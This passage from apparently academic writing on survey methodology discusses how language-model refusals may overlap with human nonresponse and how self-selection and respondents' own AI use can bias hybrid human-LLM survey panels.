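Model refusals and human nonresponse could plausibly overlap, since models left blank some of the European Social Survey questions that people skip most. A researcher can compare how often the simulations refused for people who declined to answer and for people who answered. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would not prove that the human answers are safe to use, since people's opinions might still affect whether they answer.

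The human sample may be a selected one too, because people's willingness to take part can depend on whether the survey also uses language models. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, plan a long-running survey that combines people with language models and corrects the simulated answers. In a pilot with 1,201 people in Germany, recruited through Prolific, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary survey panel and 69% said the same of a hybrid one. Those willing to join the hybrid panel had more positive attitudes to AI and differed in their political leanings.

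Participants also have to answer the questions themselves. In the same pilot, 6% of participants said they used AI to write answers or choose options in their work on the platform. If they did so on a sensitive question, the model's cautious answers could enter the data meant to correct for them.
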